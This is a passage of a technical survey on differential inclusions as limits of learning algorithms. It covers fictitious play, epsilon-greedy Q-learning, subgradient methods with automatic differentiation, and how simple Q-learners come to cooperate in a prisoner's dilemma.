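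In matching pennies, let p and q again be the two players' recorded frequencies of heads. The amount that the players could gain in total by switching to best responses is

W = |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|.

If p and q are both above 1/2, player 1 plays heads and player 2 plays tails. Then dp/dt = 1 − p and dq/dt = −q, so W = 2p + 2q − 2 falls at rate W. W falls at this rate in the other three quarters of the square too, so it shrinks like e^(−t), and the records converge to the Nash equilibrium. Josef Hofbauer and Sylvain Sorin proved more generally that the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game form the global attractor of this inclusion.

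The inclusion gives the right limit for matching pennies but the wrong speed. It predicts that the error decays like e^(−t), which is of order 1/n when the step sizes are 1/n. Actual play converges more slowly because a player overshoots slightly each time the best response changes. If both players start with heads and an indifferent player repeats the previous action, W is close to 2/√n after n rounds. At round 10,000 this is 0.02, a hundred times what the inclusion predicts. Play is also far from random at that point, since each player shows the same side of the coin for about 400 rounds in a row.

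For games in which all players receive the same payoff U, Benaïm and colleagues show that U rises along a solution at least as fast as the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response. This sum is never negative and is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so −U is a Lyapunov function. In finite games, fictitious play therefore approaches a connected set of Nash equilibria with the same payoff. A coordination game with two players and two actions each has three separate equilibria, and play converges to one of them.

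That equilibrium can be the unstable mixed one. In the earlier matching game, suppose player 1 chooses A in round 1 and player 2 chooses B. Each then responds to the other's choice, so in round 2 player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses A. Each player has now chosen A and B once, so both are indifferent. If they break the tie by returning to their first choices, the same two rounds repeat forever. The records of past choices converge to the mixed equilibrium, where independent choices would match half the time, but the players never match. Stochastic fictitious play escapes such a point, but the avoidance theorem behind that result assumes persistent noise and a smooth averaged update, and classical fictitious play has neither.

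An inclusion may also allow so many velocities that it predicts very little. Benaïm and colleagues study a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each player cooperates while their average payoff is above the other's and defects once it has fallen too far behind. If at least one player gradually lowers their probability of cooperating as they fall behind, both players' averages converge to the payoff from mutual cooperation, provided that the payoff from cooperating against a defector is low enough. If both switch abruptly as soon as they fall behind, the averages still become equal. But wherever they are equal, the inclusion allows movement towards any feasible pair of payoffs, so it does not determine the long-run level of cooperation.

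### Q-learning with ε-greedy choices

An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. When a different action comes to have the highest estimate, the choice probabilities jump, and the states the learner visits and the averaged update change too. Gopalan and Thoppe analyse this for a single agent. In their version, every update uses a state drawn from the long-run distribution of the current policy, which idealises sampling from a large replay buffer.

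Suppose first that the agent keeps a table. Then the averaged update for each entry is

(frequency of that state and action) × (target − current value).

The frequencies jump when the greedy policy changes, but the target does not. At a jump, the inclusion averages the frequencies, so each entry still moves towards its target at some positive speed. Gopalan and Thoppe show that the largest error falls at least as fast as

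e^(−p(1−γ)t),

where p is the smallest frequency of any state and action under any ε-greedy policy. The table therefore converges to the optimal values. The guaranteed rate can be very low. With ε = 0.05, two actions and two equally frequent states, p is 0.0125. At γ = 0.9, the bound then takes 800 units of clock time to fall by a factor of 2.7.

When a weighted sum of features replaces the table, the weights must balance errors in different states. The best balance depends on how often each state occurs, which changes with the policy. The space of weights divides into regions, one for each greedy policy, and within a region the averaged update is linear, b − Aθ, where A and b depend on the policy. If the agent never changed its policy, the weights θ would tend to that policy's target, A⁻¹b. The target is an attractor if it lies inside the policy's own region. If it lies in another region,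 the weights move towards it until they cross the boundary and the policy changes.

Suppose there is a single weight θ. Policy 1 is greedy for θ > 0 and its data pull θ towards −1, while policy 2 is greedy for θ < 0 and its data pull θ towards 3. At θ = 0 the velocities are −1 and 3, so by Filippov's rule the weight stays at zero and policy 1 is greedy three quarters of the time. The policy therefore keeps switching even though the weight converges, a behaviour that reinforcement learning researchers have observed since the 1990s and call "chattering".

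Replacing the jump with a softmax removes the discontinuity but not necessarily the switching. In this example, with a temperature of 0.01, the equilibrium moves to θ = 0.011 and has an eigenvalue of about −77. With a fixed step size above 0.026, the weight would overshoot the equilibrium by more each time and keep jumping from one side to the other.

The main theorem of Gopalan and Thoppe covers both Q-learning and SARSA, a variant that uses the next action's value instead of the maximum. If the matrix A is positive definite for every policy, the weights stay bounded and approach an internally chain transitive set of the inclusion. SARSA meets this condition whenever every ε-greedy policy has a unique long-run distribution, but Q-learning may not. If the condition fails, the weights still approach such a set in runs where they stay bounded.

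One of their test problems has two states, two actions and features that can represent the optimal values exactly. They ran a linear version of DQN, a Q-learning method with a replay buffer and a target network, three times from the same starting weights. One run found the optimal policy, another converged to a worse policy, and the third kept switching between two suboptimal ones. The inclusion for their idealised version has an equilibrium for each of these outcomes, and a fourth that is unstable. They do not prove formally that it has no other chain transitive sets, and they argue only informally that noise drives the weights away from the unstable equilibrium. In a second problem, the inclusion has one attractor, and its greedy policy is the worst of the four possible. Every run therefore converges to the worst policy, and more data or smaller steps would not help.

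### Gradients at a kink in the loss

The expected loss can be smooth even when the loss on each example has a kink. For example, the loss |x − Y| has a kink at x = Y, but if Y is uniform between −1 and 1, the expected loss for x in that range is (1 + x²)/2, which is smooth. With a finite dataset, the average loss still has kinks, and the mean ODE needs a substitute for the gradient at those points.

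The standard substitute for the gradient is the Clarke subdifferential, ∂f(x). It contains all limits of gradients at nearby points where f is differentiable, and all weighted averages of those limits. For f(x) = |x|, ∂f(0) is the interval [−1, 1]. A point x is critical if ∂f(x) contains the zero vector. The stochastic subgradient method takes noisy steps along the negative of some element of ∂f(x), and its differential inclusion is dx/dt ∈ −∂f(x).

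Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, prove that every limit point of the stochastic subgradient method is critical and that the loss converges. They make much the same assumptions as Borkar about boundedness, noise and step sizes. They also assume that the loss is tame, which roughly means that its graph consists of finitely many smooth pieces that fit together regularly. The losses of standard deep networks are tame, and so is any function built from polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and maxima, if it has no infinitely steep parts.

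The proof uses a chain rule, which for a tame loss holds along any reasonable path. At almost every time, the loss changes at the rate v · dx/dt, and every v in ∂f(x) gives the same rate. For a solution of the inclusion, it follows that

df/dt = −(distance from zero to ∂f(x))².

The loss therefore decreases until the solution reaches a critical point. For example, take

f(x, y) = 3|x − y| + (x² + y²)/2.

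At a point (c, c) on the kink, ∂f consists of the vectors (c + 3s, c − 3s) with s between −1 and 1. The shortest is (c, c), so the solution slides along the kink with velocity (−c, −c), and the loss falls at rate 2c² until it reaches its minimum at the origin. Filippov's rule gives the same velocity. Because the loss is continuous, its slope along the kink is the same on both sides, so the weights in Filippov's rule do not affect the sliding velocity. The weights do matter for learning rules that don't follow a loss, as in the example where the speeds along the line were 1 and 5.

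Critical points can still be poor solutions. The loss f(x) = (1 − max(x, 0))² has its minimum at x = 1 but is flat for x < 0, so a run that starts at a negative x stays there unless noise moves it. Zero is also critical because ∂f(0) = [−2, 0] contains 0, even though the loss falls just to the right of zero.

Without tameness, convergence to critical points can be uninformative. Davis and colleagues mention a function of one variable, with slopes never larger than 1, whose subdifferential is the same interval at every point. That interval contains zero, so every point is critical. The formula for df/dt would then give zero everywhere, although the function is not constant.

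Subgradient descent may not converge to a single point even when the loss is tame. Schechtman (2021), in *Stochastic Proximal Subgradient Descent Oscillates in the Vicinity of its Accumulation Set*, reports a counterexample by Ríos-Zertuche in which subgradient descent without noise has the whole unit circle as its limit set. Every point on the circle is critical and has the same loss. Schechtman proves that, with or without noise, the clock time needed to get from near one limit point to near another tends to infinity, so a long run can look as if it had converged.

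### What automatic differentiation computes

Neural network software does not compute Clarke subgradients. It applies the chain rule to each operation in turn, with a fixed convention for kinks, such as a derivative of 0 for max(0, x) at zero. Under this convention, the derivative of

max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

at zero comes out as 0. The function is simply x, so its derivative is 1.

Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels introduced conservative fields to analyse such outputs. As Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman (2021), in *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions*, explain, a conservative field D for a loss f assigns a compact set of vectors to every point and has a closed graph. Along every absolutely continuous path x(t), it satisfies

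df/dt = v · dx/dt for every v in D(x(t)), at almost every time.

For the function x, D(x) can be {1} everywhere except at zero, where it can be [0, 1]. A path that crosses zero spends no time there, and a path that stays there has zero velocity, so the extra vectors never affect the equation. In general, a conservative field equals the gradient except on a set of volume zero. Le (2024), in *Nonsmooth nonconvex stochastic heavy ball*, notes that sums and compositions preserve this property, which is why conservative fields cover backpropagation. If D is replaced by its convex hull, the loss still decreases along solutions of dx/dt ∈ −D(x).

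The drawback is that D can contain the zero vector where ∂f does not, which creates artificial critical points. Averaging over training examples can do this too, even with correct Clarke subgradients. Suppose a dataset has two examples, with losses 2 max(x, 0) and 2 min(x, 0). Their average is x, which has slope 1 everywhere. But 0 is a valid subgradient of each loss at zero, so a learner that uses it stops there. With a fixed step size of 0.01, a run that starts at x = 1 moves down in steps of 0.02, lands on zero and stays there. A run that starts at 1.001 jumps over zero and continues downwards.

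Random starting points avoid this problem. Bianchi and colleagues show that if the starting point has a probability density, then under mild conditions the run almost surely never lands on a kink in the loss for the example it is using, so the convention makes no difference. They also prove that with a fixed step size, the parameters are eventually close to Clarke critical points with a probability that tends to one as the step size tends to zero. This second result requires the chain rule and a condition that keeps the parameters from drifting to infinity. Le proves that momentum methods with shrinking steps also avoid artificial critical points for almost all starting points.

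In *Stochastic Subgradient Methods with Guaranteed Global Stability in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, Xiao, Hu and Toh (2023) prove that the parameters stay bounded under several SGD-type methods and variants of Adam. The result requires the loss to tend to infinity as the parameters do, which a penalty on large weights can ensure. If each pass through the data uses a new random order, small step sizes keep the parameters bounded and eventually near the critical points, even if the step sizes do not shrink to zero. If the examples are drawn independently, the guarantee holds only with high probability and requires step sizes that shrink faster than 1/ln n.

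### Several players with kinked losses

If several players minimise a common loss, the results for one learner largely carry over, but the limits can differ from the Nash equilibria. Suppose one player chooses x and another chooses y in the earlier example, f = 3|x − y| + (x² + y²)/2. If both are at c, with c between −3 and 3, neither can lower the loss by moving alone, because 3|x − y| would rise by more than the quadratic term would fall. Each such point is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The players nevertheless cross the line x = y repeatedly and move along it to the origin, which minimises the loss. This could fail if they land exactly on the line, since two subgradients that the players choose separately need not combine into an element of ∂f.

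When the players have different losses, the limit set theorem still applies to the joint inclusion, but there may be no function that decreases along all its solutions. For example, suppose two players move on a circle of circumference 1, where player 1 wants to minimise the distance between them along the circle and player 2 wants to maximise it. This distance is tame, with kinks only where the players meet or are opposite each other. If they start a quarter of the circle apart and move at equal speeds, player 1 chases player 2 around the circle forever at a constant distance. No function can decrease along this solution, because the players keep returning to their starting positions. If player 1's step size is 10% larger, player 1 catches up after 2.5 units of clock time. From then on, the velocities on the two sides of the kink cancel, and both players stay at rest.

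## Two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma

When a greedy learner starts to prefer a different action, its averaged update jumps, and so does that of any other learner that is learning from its behaviour. The prisoner's dilemma is small enough to work through both effects by hand. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that simple Q-learners can spend most of their time cooperating in such games, even though they remember no past rounds and so cannot punish a defector.

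### The averaged update in each region

Each learner keeps a value for cooperation, Q_C, and one for defection, Q_D. After every round, it moves the value of the action it took towards the payoff it received, ignoring future payoffs. With ε = 0.1, it takes the higher-valued action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05.

Against an opponent whose greedy action is cooperation, cooperating has an average payoff of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, and defecting has an average payoff of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.80. Against an opponent whose greedy action is defection, the averages are 0.15 for cooperating and 1.20 for defecting. As with the earlier softmax learners, each velocity includes the probability of the action. One unit of clock time is 1/α rounds, where α is the learning rate.

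| Own greedy action | Opponent's greedy action | Velocity of Q_C | Velocity of Q_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.95 × (2.85 − Q_C) | 0.05 × (4.80 − Q_D) |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.95 × (0.15 − Q_C) | 0.05 × (1.20 − Q_D) |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.05 × (2.85 − Q_C) | 0.95 × (4.80 − Q_D) |
| Defect | Defect | 0.05 × (0.15 − Q_C) | 0.95 × (1.20 − Q_D) |

Only the region where both learners greedily defect contains its own equilibrium, at Q_C = 0.15 and Q_D = 1.20. When both greedily cooperate, the value of cooperation moves toward 2.85 and the value of defection toward 4.80, so the value of defection eventually becomes the larger of the two.

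### Sliding when the learners are equal

Suppose that both learners start with the same values and follow the ODE exactly. They then stay equal, and their greedy actions always agree. They switch where both actions have the same value q. At that point the gap Q_C − Q_D changes at the rate

2.4675 − 0.9q under greedy cooperation, and 0.9q − 1.1325 under greedy defection.

For q above 2.742, the first rate is negative and the second positive, so both velocities point towards the switching surface and the learners slide along it. Between 1.258 and 2.742 both rates are positive, and the learners cross from defection to cooperation. Below 1.258 both velocities point away from the surface.

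Filippov's rule gives the share of time that sliding learners spend in greedy cooperation:

w = (0.9q − 1.1325) / (1.8q − 3.6).

Setting the weighted average of the two velocities to zero gives

q² − 4.0475q + 3.4275 = 0,

with solutions q = 2.841 and q = 1.206. The lower solution is on the part of the surface that repels the learners. The upper one attracts them, and w is 0.941 there. If one includes exploration, each learner cooperates in about 90% of rounds and earns 2.84 on average, compared with 1.15 when both are greedy defectors.

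The starting values determine which outcome equal learners reach. If both values start at 5, they fall to the cooperative rest point. If cooperation starts at 2 and defection at 3, the value of defection soon drops below that of cooperation, and the learners again end up cooperating. But if cooperation starts at 1 and defection at 2, the value of defection never falls below 1.20, and the learners defect permanently.

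### Why defection looks no better than cooperation

At the cooperative rest point, both learners estimate the value of defection at 2.84, the same as cooperation. This is a large error, because against an opponent who cooperated in 90% of rounds independently of the learner's choices, defection would yield about 4.59 and cooperation 2.69.

The error arises because the learners switch together. About 54% of a learner's defections occur while the opponent is also a greedy defector, and these yield an average payoff of only 1.20. The rest occur while the opponent is a greedy cooperator and yield 4.80 on average, so the average over all defections is 2.84. By contrast, only 0.3% of a learner's cooperative choices occur while the opponent is a greedy defector, so the learner rarely samples the low payoff of cooperating in that situation.

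Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the learners' estimates "spontaneous coupling". In their simulations it produces irregular cycles. While both learners cooperate, occasional experiments raise the estimated value of defection until one learner switches. The other then earns much less by cooperating and soon switches too. Mutual defection quickly lowers the estimated value of defection, but that of cooperation hardly changes because neither learner tries it often. Both therefore return to cooperation at nearly the same time.

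### The theorem and the simulations

In Banchio and Mantegazza's main game, each player either keeps two dollars or puts them into a pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. For equal learners, they prove that a cooperative rest point exists if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At g = 1.8, the learners would have to explore in at least 67% of rounds to rule out the rest point. For the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the equation for the rest point has a solution for ε up to about 0.35, which agrees with the condition that Banchio and Mantegazza derive for general prisoner's dilemmas. Both thresholds are well above the usual exploration rates for Q-learning in games, which are 0.1 or less.

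Simulations of the pool game used ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05, a discount factor of 0.9 and high initial Q-values. The learners settled on mutual defection only when g was low. For higher g they mostly cooperated, and the share of time they spent cooperating was close to what Filippov's rule gives.

This agreement goes further than the paper's tracking theorem, which assumes a fixed step size and holds only while the ODE solution stays inside one region of greedy actions. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a solution exists for motion on the switching surface, but they don't prove that the learners follow it. With shrinking steps, the limit set theorem for differential inclusions fills part of this gap, because the values are bounded and the noise has zero conditional mean. But that theorem applies to the inclusion for all four values, in which the two learners' values may differ.

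### What the equality assumption hides

The values of two real learners do not stay equal, because the learners choose different actions in 9.5% of rounds even when both prefer the same one, and each such round changes their values differently. They then also visit the regions where one learner's greedy action is to cooperate and the other's is to defect.

Each learner now has its own switching surface. Where the two surfaces meet, there are four velocities to average instead of two, and Filippov's rule no longer fixes all the weights. Suppose the learners spend 2% of the time with only the first preferring cooperation and 2% with only the second. The velocities then balance at a common value of 2.78, with 88% of the time in mutual greedy cooperation and 8% in mutual greedy defection. Other small shares of disagreement give other balances, so the inclusion has a range of rest points, and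 assuming equality picks out the one at 2.84.

Banchio and Mantegazza try a rule that gives unique weights if all four velocities push each learner towards its own surface. For the payoffs here, this condition holds only above a common value of 4.91. Every value moves towards a target of at most 4.80, so the learners drift down out of this range and cannot come to rest in it.

The equations for the paper's own game had chaotic solutions when the starting values were unequal. The distance between two solutions with nearly identical starts grew by about 20 orders of magnitude before it levelled off. Even so, one solution spent over 90% of its time in a small region where each learner valued the two actions almost equally. The analysis of equal learners therefore seems to describe the average behaviour fairly well, although the cycles do not shrink to a point.

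The calculation for equal learners suggests why the cycles persist. Suppose disagreement has pushed all four values down to 2.6. Because this is below 2.742, the learners leave the surface and both prefer cooperation. The value of cooperation recovers quickly, while the value of defection rises slowly and catches up after about two units of clock time, or 200 rounds with α = 0.01. Reducing α makes this loop take more rounds but does not make it smaller.

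### Changes that remove the cooperation

The coupling depends on the learner updating its greedy action 19 times as often as its other action. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner that updates all its actions at the same speed will learn a dominant strategy if the game has one and its opponents keep trying all their actions. Their proof covers a broad class of rules and does not assume that the learners are equal.

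One way to equalise the speeds is to update both values after every round, using for the action not played the payoff it would have earned against the opponent's actual choice. In the example, the gap Q_C − Q_D then moves towards 2.85 − 4.80 = −1.95 if the opponent is a greedy cooperator and towards 0.15 − 1.20 = −1.05 if the opponent is a greedy defector. The gap becomes negative in either case, so both learners end up defecting. Dividing each step by the probability of the chosen action, as some of the earlier rules do, gives the same average update without needing the payoff of the other action.

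Learning in batches can have a similar effect. Suppose a learner averages the results for each action over 64 rounds and then updates the value of every action that occurred. At ε = 0.1, even the less preferred action occurs in 96% of batches, so the two values change at nearly the same speed. For the payoffs here, the sliding region then disappears from the range of possible values. A simulation with batches can therefore give a different result from one with single updates, even with the same learning and exploration rates.

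Firms in a market can end up worse off when they compete more. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers who learned which of three keywords to bid on, where bidding on all three was a dominant strategy. More than half of the 50 runs reached that strategy, but in 18 runs neither advertiser bid on the other's brand name, which raised each one's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. An auctioneer can prevent this by telling bidders after each auction what they would have had to pay for the items they did not win, so that they can update their estimate of every option's value.

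### Learners with memory

If learners can condition their actions on past play, cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. In *Deep Learning to Collude*, Possnig studies actor-critic learners, which keep a policy and a separate estimate of its value. Their actions can depend on a state, such as last period's price. Possnig proves that, with shrinking step sizes, their policies approach an internally chain transitive set of a differential inclusion that accounts for any lasting bias in the estimates. If the bias is small, the policies converge with positive probability to a point near any given stable equilibrium, and they never converge to a linearly unstable one.

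These stability results require the averaged update to be smooth near the equilibrium, so they do not cover the Q-learners' cooperative rest point, where the averaged update is discontinuous. The more general result about the limit set allows discontinuities but does not rule out cycles.

Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove a lock-in result for Q-learners who remember a fixed number of rounds. In a strict equilibrium of the repeated game, each player would lose by deviating after any history. If the learners start close enough to the Q-values for such an equilibrium, and their step sizes are small enough and shrink over time, their greedy policies never change, with probability as close to one as desired. With enough memory and patience, such equilibria can come close to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than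 the minimum the other can hold them to, which is 1 in this prisoner's dilemma. But the theorem does not give the probability that the learners get close to such an equilibrium in the first place.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates cooperation that rests on mistaken estimates from cooperation that is in each learner's interest. It studies donation games, where a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. For equal learners without memory, Geng and colleagues find the same kind of cooperative rest point, which exists if ε < 1 − √(c/b). The pool game is a donation game with b = g and c = 2 − g, so this is Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold in different notation. Geng and colleagues attribute the rest point to insufficient exploration and biased estimates.

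With one round of memory, they identify a better-founded form of cooperation called win-stay, lose-shift. A player cooperates if both players chose the same action in the previous round and defects otherwise. If exploration is rare, this is a stable equilibrium of Q-learning when the discount factor exceeds c/(b − c). In their simulations with b = 5 and c = 1, learners who started as defectors learned to play it. Mutual defection was also stable, but random variation between batches moved the learners out of it.

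The payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 do not form a donation game and are less favourable to win-stay, lose-shift. A player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so anyone who discounts the future gains by defecting.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, ask how much time learners with one round of memory spend cooperating if they never stop exploring. They compare win-stay, lose-shift with constant defection by the smallest difference between action values in each, since noise must reverse such a difference before a learner changes strategy. For payoffs R for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating alone, T for defecting alone and P for mutual defection, they predict that cooperation dominates if the discount factor exceeds

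2(T + P − R − S) / ( (1 − ε) × ( 2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T) ) ).

For the payoffs here and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.02. Discount factors are below 1, so it predicts that defection dominates however patient the learners are. But the equal learners without memory spend 94% of their time in greedy cooperation if they start with high values.

The formula is a heuristic, but Meylahn and Schäfer tested it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, including the present payoffs divided by five. They scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection took up most of the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation did. Near the boundary and on the cooperative side of it, the learners often chose different actions, so the formula is better at predicting when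 mutual defection stops dominating than when mutual cooperation starts to.

### Step size, noise or multiple solutions

The ODE for equal learners predicts a constant value of 2.84, but simulated values keep cycling. Part of this cycling comes from the step size α. Equal learners overshoot the switching surface by an amount proportional to α, even when they use expected payoffs instead of random ones.

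At α = 0.05, noise alone is also often enough to push the learners out of the sliding region. While both learners prefer cooperation, the value of cooperation fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.10, which is as large as the distance between the rest point and the lower end of the region. At α = 0.001, the standard deviation is only 0.015.

The cycles that remain for small α arise instead from differences between the learners. Unequal learners can follow many solutions that the equal-learner equation leaves out, and their cycles persist even without noise or discrete steps. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the remaining gap between the predicted and simulated shares of cooperation to this asymmetry. To separate its effect from those of noise and discrete steps, one could run unequal learners on expected payoffs, which removes the noise, and then shrink the steps by reducing α while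 keeping the total clock time the same. Any cycles that do not shrink come from the dynamics of unequal learners.

Over long runs, noise also moves learners between defection and cooperation. At the defecting equilibrium with α = 0.05, a learner could raise the value of cooperation above 1.20 by cooperating nine times and meeting a cooperating opponent each time. The probability of nine such meetings in a row is 0.05⁹, or about two in a trillion. At α = 0.3, two meetings are enough, with probability 1 in 400. Whether defection appears permanent in a simulation of this game can therefore depend on the learning rate alone.

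Meylahn and Schäfer found a similar dependence in learners with memory. When the learning and exploration rates were both low, runs from different starting values still had different shares of cooperation after 200 million rounds. At higher rates, the effect of the starting values disappeared. Their main tests therefore use rates of at least 0.1, where the long-run shares can be measured but the steps are too large for the ODE to approximate individual runs closely.
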